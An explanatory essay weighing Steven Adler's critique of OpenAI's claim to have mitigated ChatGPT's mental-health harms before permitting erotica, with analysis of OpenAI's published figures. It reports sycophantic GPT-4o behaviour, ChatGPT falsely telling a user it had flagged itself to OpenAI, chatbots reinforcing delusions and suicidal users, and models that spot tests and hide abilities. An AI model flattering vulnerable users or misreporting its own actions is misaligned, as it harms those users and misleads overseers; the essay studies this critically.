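# Steven Adler's critique of OpenAI's claims about erotica and mental-health safeguards

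## What had OpenAI announced, and why did Steven Adler object?

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, and said that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems associated with ChatGPT. Two weeks later Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, replied in an opinion article in *The New York Times*. He objected that OpenAI was asking the public to take the mental-health claim on trust. He did not object to erotica as such.

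ChatGPT answers typed messages using a language model, software that has learned from vast amounts of writing how to continue a passage. It had about 800 million weekly users that October, according to Deepfake Watch's *OpenAI Promises User Protection While Racing Toward Erotica*, so even a rare problem can affect many people. The planned setting for erotic text conversations with adults later became known as adult mode.

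### Adler's four years at OpenAI

Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020, when it had roughly 180 staff. He described four jobs there in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He first ran product safety, then led the deployment of GPT-4 up to the first approvals for early use. He next moved to the governance team, where he and his colleague Rosie Campbell led tests for dangerous capabilities. His last job was research on AI agents and on preparing for much more capable systems. Deepfake Watch says he led product safety from 2020 to 2024, but by his own account that was only the first of the four jobs.

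Adler's product safety job involved deciding which uses of OpenAI's models to allow, writing the rules, finding out who broke them and deciding how to respond. When he arrived, the company had banned some uses but had no content policy, and its content filter was, as he remembered it, "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to adjust the confidence threshold at which the filter flagged text. He later worked on a replacement, and then on the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers.

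Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Adler left late in 2024 and announced it in January 2025, calling the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble". He has since written independently, mostly in his own newsletter, and was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control. So he was already a public critic of the company by October 2025. He knew first-hand about the 2021 decisions, but left before OpenAI built the safeguards Altman was talking about.

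### AI Dungeon and the ban of 2021

The op-ed begins with an episode from the spring of 2021. Adler did not name the customer, but the details match AI Dungeon, a text role-playing game from a Utah startup called Latitude. The fullest contemporary account is Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). A player types what a character does or says, the model writes what happens next, and the story continues for as long as the player likes. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 on an older, openly released OpenAI model, then moved it in July 2020 to GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as a commercial service. OpenAI used the game in its marketing and exempted Latitude from its requirement that most customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content.

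Deepfake Watch quotes Adler as writing that the game had become a "hotbed of sexual fantasies". Some of the stories involved children or violent abductions. Players often started them, but they were "sometimes steered by the A.I. itself".

Reporting from 2021 supports that last point. Wired found players who complained that the game raised sexual themes unprompted, in one case after a player tried to mount a dragon. Others had noticed from the early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* describes how a story about a princess saving her kingdom turned graphic on the reporter's first try with safe mode off. Latitude later explained in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that the problem came partly from unsafe material in the text it had used to give the model extra training. It removed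 that material and trained the model again, then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. Latitude also admitted that some players had lost their accounts over passages they hadn't written.

OpenAI told Wired that it discovered the stories about children in April 2021, through a new monitoring system, and asked Latitude to act immediately. Altman called this an easy moderation decision and said that such stories were "not the future for AI" that anyone wanted. Latitude, however, says it noticed early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and started the talks with OpenAI itself. Both accounts are consistent with the date Adler gives.

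What happened next shows how poor the tools were. Latitude switched on a hastily built filter on 26 April without warning players, Utah Business reported. The filter flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle and, in another story, blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye. Staff also began reading private stories that the filter had flagged. Players revolted, and Latitude ended the manual reviews that August.

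Adler also cited an analysis in which more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". His source is almost certainly the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), which uses the same phrase and gives nearly the same figure. An outside security researcher, known online as AetherDevSecOps, wrote it after finding a flaw that exposed every story in the game. The researcher downloaded the adventures that players had created over four days in April 2021 and removed duplicates, the opening prompts and anything past a user's fifth story. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player entries. In 31.4% of these adventures, a player had typed a word that has only a sexual use, and the researcher counted these as explicit. Including words that are only sometimes sexual raised the share to 46.3%.

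The researcher called these figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But one explicit word was enough to mark a long story, so the share of sexual text could have been much smaller than 31%. The count also left out everything the model wrote, so it cannot show how often the model introduced the sexual content. It did not separately identify stories about children or measure players' attachment to the game. The figures do show that sex was a very common use of one of OpenAI's best-known products.

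OpenAI tightened its rules in two steps. In the spring, by Latitude's account, it prohibited content about the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude agreed with that rule but promised its players that consensual adult stories could stay. The wider ban seems to have come in November, though Adler gave no exact date and said only that it followed months of debate. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* records a new "Content guidelines" section on 15 November 2021. Three days later OpenAI (2021) opened GPT-3 to developers without a waiting list, and AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) listed adult sexual content among the things the guidelines prohibited.

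### The reason Adler gives for the ban

"It's not that erotica is bad per se," Adler wrote, as quoted in Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*. The team had seen "clear warning signs" of intense emotional attachment to chatbots, and he thought volatile sexual exchanges were riskiest for users who already seemed to be struggling with their mental health. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a shortened reprint of the op-ed, he added that the team chose to wait because it lacked the means to manage erotic use safely, and that it had no wish to police morals.

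The current term for the worry is emotional reliance: attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was concerned about attachment at the time or whether Adler came to see it that way after the events of 2025. Press coverage from 2021 is about child sexual content, bad filters and privacy, and attachment does not come up as a motive for OpenAI. But Adler had told much the same story months before Altman's announcement, in the podcast interview where he recalled early debates at OpenAI about AI companions, chatbots as a light form of therapy for people in distress, and erotica. Attachment was visible among players too. One man told Vice that he had come to AI Dungeon from Replika, a companion chatbot, and used both as a private outlet for feelings he could not show elsewhere. Another player was using the game to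 work through childhood sexual abuse. Both said that it helped them, which suggests that strong attachment is not always harmful. A company that wants to allow attachment but prevent harm has to be able to tell when attachment is harmful.

### From the ban to October 2025

OpenAI had loosened its ban on erotica well before Altman's post. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Adler had noticed the shift and attributed it partly to better detection tools and partly to competition, since allowing something seemed to add little risk once another developer already allowed it.

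Over the same months, the mental-health problem became much harder to ignore. Many users loved the warmth of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT until the summer, but it was also prone to sycophancy, meaning that it tended to agree with and flatter users even when they were wrong or unwell. Journalists and some clinicians linked that tendency to "chatbot psychosis" or "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August, some users reacted as if they had lost a person. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes one who had called an earlier model "my only friend". OpenAI then brought GPT-4o back.

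That same month, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that he had discussed methods with ChatGPT. Meanwhile, Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that he was proud the company had resisted temptations such as a "sex bot avatar". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) mentions this remark alongside the erotica plan, which came two months later.

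### Altman's two posts

Altman opened his four-paragraph post of 14 October, which Defector's *Soon ChatGPT Will Be Able To Botch Math Problems* reproduces in full, by saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems.

Altman then made the claim that Adler would contest. He said OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools", so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He did not name the tools or give figures for how common the problems had been or now were, so readers could not tell how much they had lessened. Keegan, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, also pointed out that Altman had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only a little over a month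 earlier, which left most of the 120 days still to run.

The post also promised a version of ChatGPT within weeks that would have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o and could "act like a friend" if the user wanted. This drew less attention than the erotica, but it is at least as relevant to users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

Finally, OpenAI said that in December, as it checked ages more fully, it would allow "erotica for verified adults" under its principle of treating adult users like adults. An age check can keep children out, but it cannot identify adults who are delusional or suicidal, and Adler says he had worried in 2021 about vulnerable users of any age. For these users, the plan's safety depended on OpenAI's earlier claim that the serious issues were under control.

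Altman wrote in another post on 15 October that the erotica point "blew up" far more than he had expected, and that he had meant it as one example of giving adults more freedom. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) quotes his statement that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world." Altman compared the policy to the age limits on R-rated films. He said OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, would still refuse things that harm others, and would treat users in a mental-health crisis very differently from everyone else.

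This second post addressed the gap that an age check leaves, but only with a promise. As The Daily Beast noted, Altman did not explain how OpenAI would recognise a user in crisis or what it would do differently for one. OpenAI gave more detail on age. Its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes age prediction, software that estimates from account signals and behaviour whether a user is under 18. In doubtful cases ChatGPT would default to the version for minors, and in some places OpenAI might ask for identification. It was also unclear whether "erotica" meant text alone or images as well. Gizmodo raised that question in *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups* but had no answer when it published.

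### The wellbeing council

On the day of Altman's first post, OpenAI also published *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, the council had eight members from psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. They would advise on what healthy interaction with AI looks like and question the company, but OpenAI remained responsible for the decisions.

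Nothing in the announcement indicates that these experts had approved the erotica plan or vouched for the mitigation claim, though the timing might suggest it. The announcement does not mention erotica, and its example of the members' influence is parental controls, including the wording of the message a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI had consulted many of the members informally earlier in the year, but the full council had first met only the week before. A separate group of clinicians was testing ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI wrote that it would have more to share "soon" about improvements to the main model.

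OpenAI published those results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Adler's op-ed appeared the same week. He welcomed the figures as a first step but was not persuaded that the problems were fixed. He wrote that if OpenAI had strong reason to think it was ready for erotica, "it should show its work".

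## What does the op-ed argue, and how strong is each step?

Adler's article appeared on 28 October 2025. It is short, and it moves quickly from erotica to the control of far more powerful AI. The argument has six steps:

1. Erotic exchanges can intensify a user's attachment to a chatbot, which is dangerous for some vulnerable people.
2. OpenAI says it has mitigated the mental-health problems but has shown little evidence.
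3. OpenAI's record does not justify taking its word.
4. OpenAI should therefore publish evidence before it loosens the rules, and regular reports afterwards, perhaps every quarter.
5. Competition weakens voluntary restraint, so the public may need laws as well.
6. A company that cannot show it manages visible harms has not earned trust with harder ones, such as AI models that deceive people.

Adler's complaint about missing evidence is the easiest step to accept, because Altman's post contained no figures and the ones OpenAI published the day before the op-ed included no earlier months for comparison. The other steps need more checking.

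### Erotica and attachment

Adler's main support for the link between erotica and dangerous attachment is what he saw in 2021. Later research provides some support for the link, mostly indirect. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages for 28 traits, such as delusional thinking or romantic interest. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Some of these users went on to erotic roleplay.

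This pattern fits Adler's claim, but there are other possible explanations. People who are already strongly attached may both declare love and talk for longer. The researchers also kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so they couldn't compare these users with people who showed none. Users also voiced delusions less often than usual just after their own romantic messages, which points against Adler's claim.

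Research on companion chatbots is similarly suggestive. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which draws on 8,207 accounts of relationships with chatbots from Reddit, suggests that chatbots acting as romantic partners may create more dependency than those acting as guides or caretakers. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), attachment often came with dependency as conversations grew more intimate, but the numbers are small. Emotional dependence coincided with some kind of harm 25 times, and only five of those cases involved attachment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on chatbots and mental health as limited, with small samples and no long-term studies.

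It is also unclear how much of the illness comes from the chatbot. Researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious illness. *You're Not Crazy*, a clinical case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), also leaves open how many reported cases are new psychosis rather than existing illness getting worse. This uncertainty does little to weaken Adler's argument, which requires only that chatbots can make things worse for people who are already vulnerable. His first step is plausible but unproven, mainly because none of these studies compares similar users with and without erotic conversations.

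### The sycophantic update of April 2025

The best evidence about OpenAI's record comes from the company itself. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

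The problem came from the training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update, it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new score and other changes together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

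None of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. According to DT Next, Adler says a sycophancy test costs under $10 in computing power. OpenAI's account confirms the test was missing but does not mention the cost. The figure is believable, since a simple test needs only a batch of prompts and an automatic check of the answers, but it excludes the staff time needed to design the test and interpret the results.

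The missing sycophancy test may matter less than how OpenAI handled the warnings it had. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against good test scores and a successful trial with a small group of users, and launched. It might have overruled a poor sycophancy score too. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler wondered what sycophancy tests would have shown. He tested ChatGPT that May and concluded that its sycophancy problems were "far from fixed", Futurism reported.

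The episode counts against OpenAI's judgement more than its honesty. The company noticed the problem within days, reversed the update, published a fairly frank account and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches. But Altman's October claim also rested on the company's internal judgement, which had been wrong in April.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Earlier in October 2025, Adler had published a study of one man's conversations with ChatGPT. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. The exchange took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). Brooks gave up these beliefs after about three weeks,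 with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

Adler went through the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran classifiers, automatic tools that judge whether a message has a given trait. OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness".

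These percentages describe a single conversation that Adler chose because it had gone badly. Without the same measurements for ordinary conversations, nobody can tell how unusual these percentages are. The study's stronger point is that OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged the conversation.

Adler's most troubling finding is that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI. When Brooks grew suspicious and asked it to do so, it replied that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI's staff, and later that it had submitted several critical flags, Nolan reported. The replies were so insistent that Adler, who had spent four years at the company, asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

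Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, describing the psychological harm. They sent largely generic replies, including advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Adler recommended staffing support teams with people trained for such cases. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress.

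### The deaths Adler cites

Adler mentions three deaths, two of which have led to lawsuits. The claims in these suits are allegations, not findings. The parents of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user accuse the chatbot of isolating their son and contributing to his suicide. In October, they also alleged that OpenAI had knowingly removed a safeguard that made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, Deepfake Watch reported. The other suit concerns a 14-year-old boy who used Character.AI, another company's service. It alleges that a chatbot there drew him into sexually abusive exchanges and encouraged his suicide, according to Fortune (2025).

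The third person who died was a 35-year-old man with serious mental illness. According to the DT Next reprint, he ended his life after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he loved. Nolan instead reports that the man came to believe OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software, and that police shot him after his father called them hoping to get him a psychiatric evaluation. ChatGPT's first replies that day seemed to encourage his anger, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help.

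Of the three deaths, only the Character.AI case is known to have involved sexual content. Its victim was a child, and age checks are supposed to keep children out. All three deaths came before OpenAI's October 2025 model update, so they cannot show whether it worked.

Individual cases also cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. Nolan mentions an estimate of at least 17 reported delusional spirals, at least three of them involving ChatGPT. Journalists and lawyers find the most dramatic cases, and many others may never come to light. The cases do show that the possible harm is severe, so even a low rate would matter.

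### The burden of proof and adults' freedom

Adler puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, without showing that harm was rising or that the company's fixes had failed. "People deserve more than just a company's word", he wrote, as quoted by Tangermann. His position is reasonable, because OpenAI made the claim and only OpenAI can examine conversations across the whole service. Outsiders have to rely on lawsuits and volunteers. Moore and colleagues, who recruited their participants one by one, want companies to share anonymised data on harm with independent researchers and to publish their safety results, good or bad.

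Adler proposes that OpenAI publish regular reports, which he compares to those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. In an earlier post, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he had warned that AI companies are more likely to publish findings that make them look good. Quarterly reports would be open to the same selective reporting if OpenAI could change the measures each time.

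The evidence is also worth having before a launch because, if erotic conversations turned out to be harmful, withdrawing them could hurt the most attached users a second time. Some users of companion chatbots have reported "genuine grief" when a company removed affectionate behaviour, according to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026).

But Adler does not say how far the share of users or messages showing signs of these problems would have to fall before OpenAI could go ahead. Without that threshold, his demand for evidence could become an indefinite ban.

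This strengthens the objection based on adult freedom, which Altman had raised in both his posts. Waiting restricts adults who have no mental-health problems, and it may not protect those who do, because people whom ChatGPT refuses can go elsewhere. Fortune cites research that puts the number of active users of chatbots built for romantic or sexual bonding at about 29 million.

Adler replies that erotica itself was never the problem. That answers the charge of moralising but doesn't address the burden on healthy adults. It also makes erotica seem an odd thing to single out. If attachment is the danger, a chatbot that acts like a close friend may matter far more than a single explicit story. OpenAI planned to release the friendlier personality first, and by Adler's reasoning it needed evidence for that release too.

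### Competition and the case for laws

Adler was worried about competition well before the op-ed. In April 2025, he proposed in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, a minimum testing period for advanced models and warned against relying on a "race to the top". A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to be careful.

According to DT Next, Adler wrote in the op-ed that OpenAI had warned in its charter of a race that left no time for safety. Yet when the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines in early 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and promised to bring some releases forward. Adler also wrote that xAI had published its safety framework late, that Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to have broken promises to release safety-test results before major launches, and that Anthropic had softened commitments to make them easier to meet.

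The reprint gives no dates or models for these examples, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* supports the example about OpenAI. The company launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, before publishing the model's safety report. The next day it removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assessed before releasing a model. Both facts fit Adler's explanation that competition was the cause, but neither proves it.

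There is better evidence that unsafe behaviour can be good for business. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* reports that Altman had said the "sex bot avatar" OpenAI resisted would "juice growth".

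Commercial pressure can also push companies toward restraint. Investors' concerns were among the reasons OpenAI dropped the erotica plan in March 2026, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). But those investors were alarmed by a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Restraint that comes only after a public failure is a weak substitute for rules, which supports Adler's cautious claim that laws may be necessary.

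### From visible harms to hidden ones

Adler ends by arguing that AI companies "must demonstrate they are trustworthy in managing risks today" if the public is to trust them with more powerful technology. Mental-health harms are easier to see and measure than deception by an AI model, and he notes that some models can already recognise a test and hide their abilities. He thinks companies may have to slow down while researchers invent better safety methods.

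The inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that handles sycophancy badly may still manage other risks well. According to OpenAI's account of the April update, it checked model behaviour less rigorously than dangers such as biological weapons, for which it had extensive tests.

The sycophancy episode bears on more serious risks in two ways. First, managers who launch a model despite their testers' doubts may do the same when the danger is greater. Second, OpenAI's training produced a sycophantic model even though its written rules discouraged sycophancy. If Anyone Builds It's *AI-Induced Psychosis* makes the broader point that a chatbot can explain why encouraging a delusion is wrong and still encourage it. If developers cannot reliably control a fault that users notice within days, there is reason to doubt that they can control faults that a model conceals.

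The argument works in only one direction, because success against sycophancy would not show that OpenAI was ready for deceptive models. A model that can detect a test may behave well only during it.

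## Do OpenAI's figures show that the harms were reduced?

The main evidence for Altman's claim comes from figures that OpenAI released on 27 October 2025. They give good reason to think that ChatGPT was answering distressed users better than it had in August, but they do not show that fewer users were coming to harm, because OpenAI did not give an earlier count of users in trouble or say what happened to any of them.

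OpenAI measured prevalence, which is the share of users or messages that show signs of a given problem in a given period. It also measured the compliance rate, which is the share of a model's answers that meet OpenAI's written standard for a kind of conversation. The compliance rate could rise without prevalence falling, for example if ChatGPT answered suicidal users far better but just as many kept writing to it.

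The better answers came mostly from an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) So Altman had some basis for his claim on 14 October, but the public couldn't see it until 27 October.

### How many users showed signs of trouble

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The three numbers can't be added together because some people belong to more than one group. They also don't give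 a yearly total, which depends on how many of the same people are counted each week.

OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% showed signs of heightened attachment. The message figure for suicidal thoughts or intent includes implicit signs, while the user figure includes only explicit ones.

These figures are all estimates by software that scans for warning signs, and OpenAI was open about how difficult such estimates are. A detector that catches most of the true cases will also flag some people who are fine. When the problem is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the true cases, as can happen in screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

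As a hypothetical example, suppose that 500 of 1,000,000 users are truly affected. A detector correctly flags 80% of them, or 400 people, and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, or about 300 people. The reported prevalence is therefore about 0.07%. If engineers then improve the detector so that it wrongly flags only 0.01%, or about 100 people, the reported prevalence drops to about 0.05%. That is a fall of more than a quarter, even though the same 500 users are still affected.

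Reported prevalence could also rise with no change in users' health if the engineers improved the detector to find more of the true cases.

### Comparing one period with another

OpenAI published prevalence figures for only one period, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether prevalence had risen or fallen since the spring. The company also warned that because its tools evolve, future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones".

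That warning is fair, but OpenAI could address it fairly simply. It could draw random samples of conversations from both periods and run the same version of the detector on both. Clinicians who did not know the dates could then check some flagged and some unflagged conversations from each sample to see whether the detector made more mistakes in one period than in the other. The samples would have to be large. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a million users would produce about 700 flags, and chance alone could easily move that number by 50 in either direction. A sample of 100,000 users would produce about 70 flags, give or take 16, which is too imprecise to detect a modest change.

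Privacy limits how far back OpenAI can rescan conversations. Users delete chats, and a company that respects its users shouldn't keep intimate ones for years just to rescan them. Clinicians would also be reading some of the most private things people write. OpenAI could reduce the intrusion by running the detector on its own systems, removing names before anyone reads a conversation, and publishing only totals. Or, whenever it changes detectors, it could run the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks to link the two series of figures without keeping old chats for long.

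OpenAI probably had much of what it needed to show whether the harms were reduced in the autumn of 2025. It said that bad answers had become 65% less common in live use than with the August model, so it must have found sensitive conversations under both models.

Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique on 3 November by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies. They objected that OpenAI had not described its methods in detail, had chosen its own measures and had not promised regular updates. They wanted measurements over time that would let the public judge "whether harms are actually declining". They also complained that OpenAI had not explained its choice of categories, which leave out substance abuse, for example. That is only partly fair, since OpenAI did say it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common and severe emergencies. They also called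 for safety data in real time, which seems a mistake for events this rare, because daily figures would fluctuate by chance. Quarterly figures, as Adler suggested, would be more useful.

### What prevalence cannot say about cause

Even a reliable downward trend wouldn't show what ChatGPT had caused or prevented, because many people already have the troubles they bring to it. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many people in distress.

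The share can also change because the mix of users changes. It would fall if millions of people joined to use ChatGPT for office work, or if the most troubled users left for another chatbot. It might rise because people felt safer telling ChatGPT that they were suicidal, which would be good if ChatGPT then got them to call someone.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how people fared after their conversations and compare them with similar people who had used a different version of ChatGPT or none. OpenAI's release includes neither this comparison nor any data on outcomes, such as how many flagged users called a helpline, saw a doctor, recovered or died.

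Outsiders can't supply the missing data. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Its founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone looking for therapy, which is a reason not to look for harm only among people who ask for help. But people chose to send in their accounts, so the collection can't show how common such spirals are or how often the chatbot caused them.

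### How much the answers improved

OpenAI's evidence on the quality of ChatGPT's answers is stronger. It comes from live use, clinicians and automated tests, and all three suggest that the answers improved. But they do not all compare the new model with the same earlier model.

| Kind of conversation | Live use: fewer non-compliant answers than the August GPT-5 | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated tests: compliance rate, August to October GPT-5 |
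|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% |

The live-use figures matter most, since they concern real users. But OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction in bad answers, not the rate before or after. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

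The 65% reduction in the failure rate also doesn't measure the number of bad answers, which depends on how many sensitive conversations there are. Suppose ChatGPT has 1,000 such conversations a week and answers badly in 10% of them, or 100. If the failure rate falls by 65%, to 3.5%, but the number of conversations triples, ChatGPT gives 105 bad answers a week. There is no sign that these conversations tripled between August and October 2025, but OpenAI's plan for a friendlier chatbot that also offers erotica might well attract more emotionally attached users.

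The automated scores look the most impressive, but they need the most care to interpret. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and used language models to grade the answers. It said that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Choosing cases this way also slightly exaggerates the newer model's improvement, because the cases were picked partly for the older model's mistakes. This may explain some of the jump from 27% to 92%, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

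The clinicians saw a smaller improvement when they compared the new model with GPT-4o, judging more than 1,800 answers in all. On these hard cases, the new model still gave about half to three-fifths as many undesired answers as GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The automated gains may look larger because the August GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in such conversations, or clinicians may be stricter than automated graders. OpenAI did not publish the comparison that would show which explanation is right.

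Clinicians also disagreed with each other. Two of them reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. A compliance rate of 97% means that an automated grader judged 97% of answers to meet OpenAI's standard. Because clinicians disagree, it doesn't mean that any particular psychiatrist would be satisfied with 97% of them.

One answer that OpenAI chose as a good example illustrates the problem. When a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, ChatGPT encourages them to value human company, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier or better. Platformer objected that the question invites the user to compliment ChatGPT and keep chatting.

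Safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations, but it listed this result under suicide and self-harm. The result does not show how the model would have handled someone like Allan Brooks, whose delusion grew over 300 hours.

None of the tests involved a model that was allowed to write erotica. The closest measure in the addendum is a score for avoiding prohibited sexual or exploitative content, which rose from 0.785 to 0.910. That is evidence that the model had become better at refusing. Adler worried about what happens to vulnerable adults when the model writes erotica for them, and OpenAI had published nothing on that.

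### What OpenAI has measured since

Platformer hoped that within six months to a year OpenAI would publish new data showing whether prevalence had fallen. More than a year later, OpenAI does not appear to have published the weekly percentages again. Quarterly reports would have produced at least four sets of figures by now. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the old rates still held, which nobody outside the company knows, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

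OpenAI has, however, kept its promise to make mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard tests. It has come closest to repeating the October measurements in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, two weeks after the op-ed. GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational than the model it replaced. It scored 0.945 on the hard emotional-reliance cases, down from the older model's 0.986, which means it failed about four times as often. On mental health it scored 0.883, down from 0.944.

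OpenAI also compared the two models in live use. The new model again seemed slightly worse on emotional reliance and slightly better on mental health, but too few relevant conversations came up for either result to be reliable. It still did better than the August model. To OpenAI's credit, it published the unfavourable results. They suggest that a more engaging style can make a model somewhat less safe, though other changes to the model may explain them.

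The same card shows why OpenAI's warning about comparisons was justified. It gave the August GPT-5 a score of 0.688 on emotional reliance, but the October card had given the same model 0.507 two weeks earlier. Comparing one score from each card would therefore suggest that an unchanged model had improved. Comparisons within each card are much more consistent. In both cards, the October model failed about 95% less often than the August one.

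The November card also reports that GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, scored only 0.466 on the hard mental-health cases, which tempers the good news from October. Its successor scored 0.684. In October, OpenAI had said that it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models, so the effect on users depended on how reliably ChatGPT recognised those conversations.

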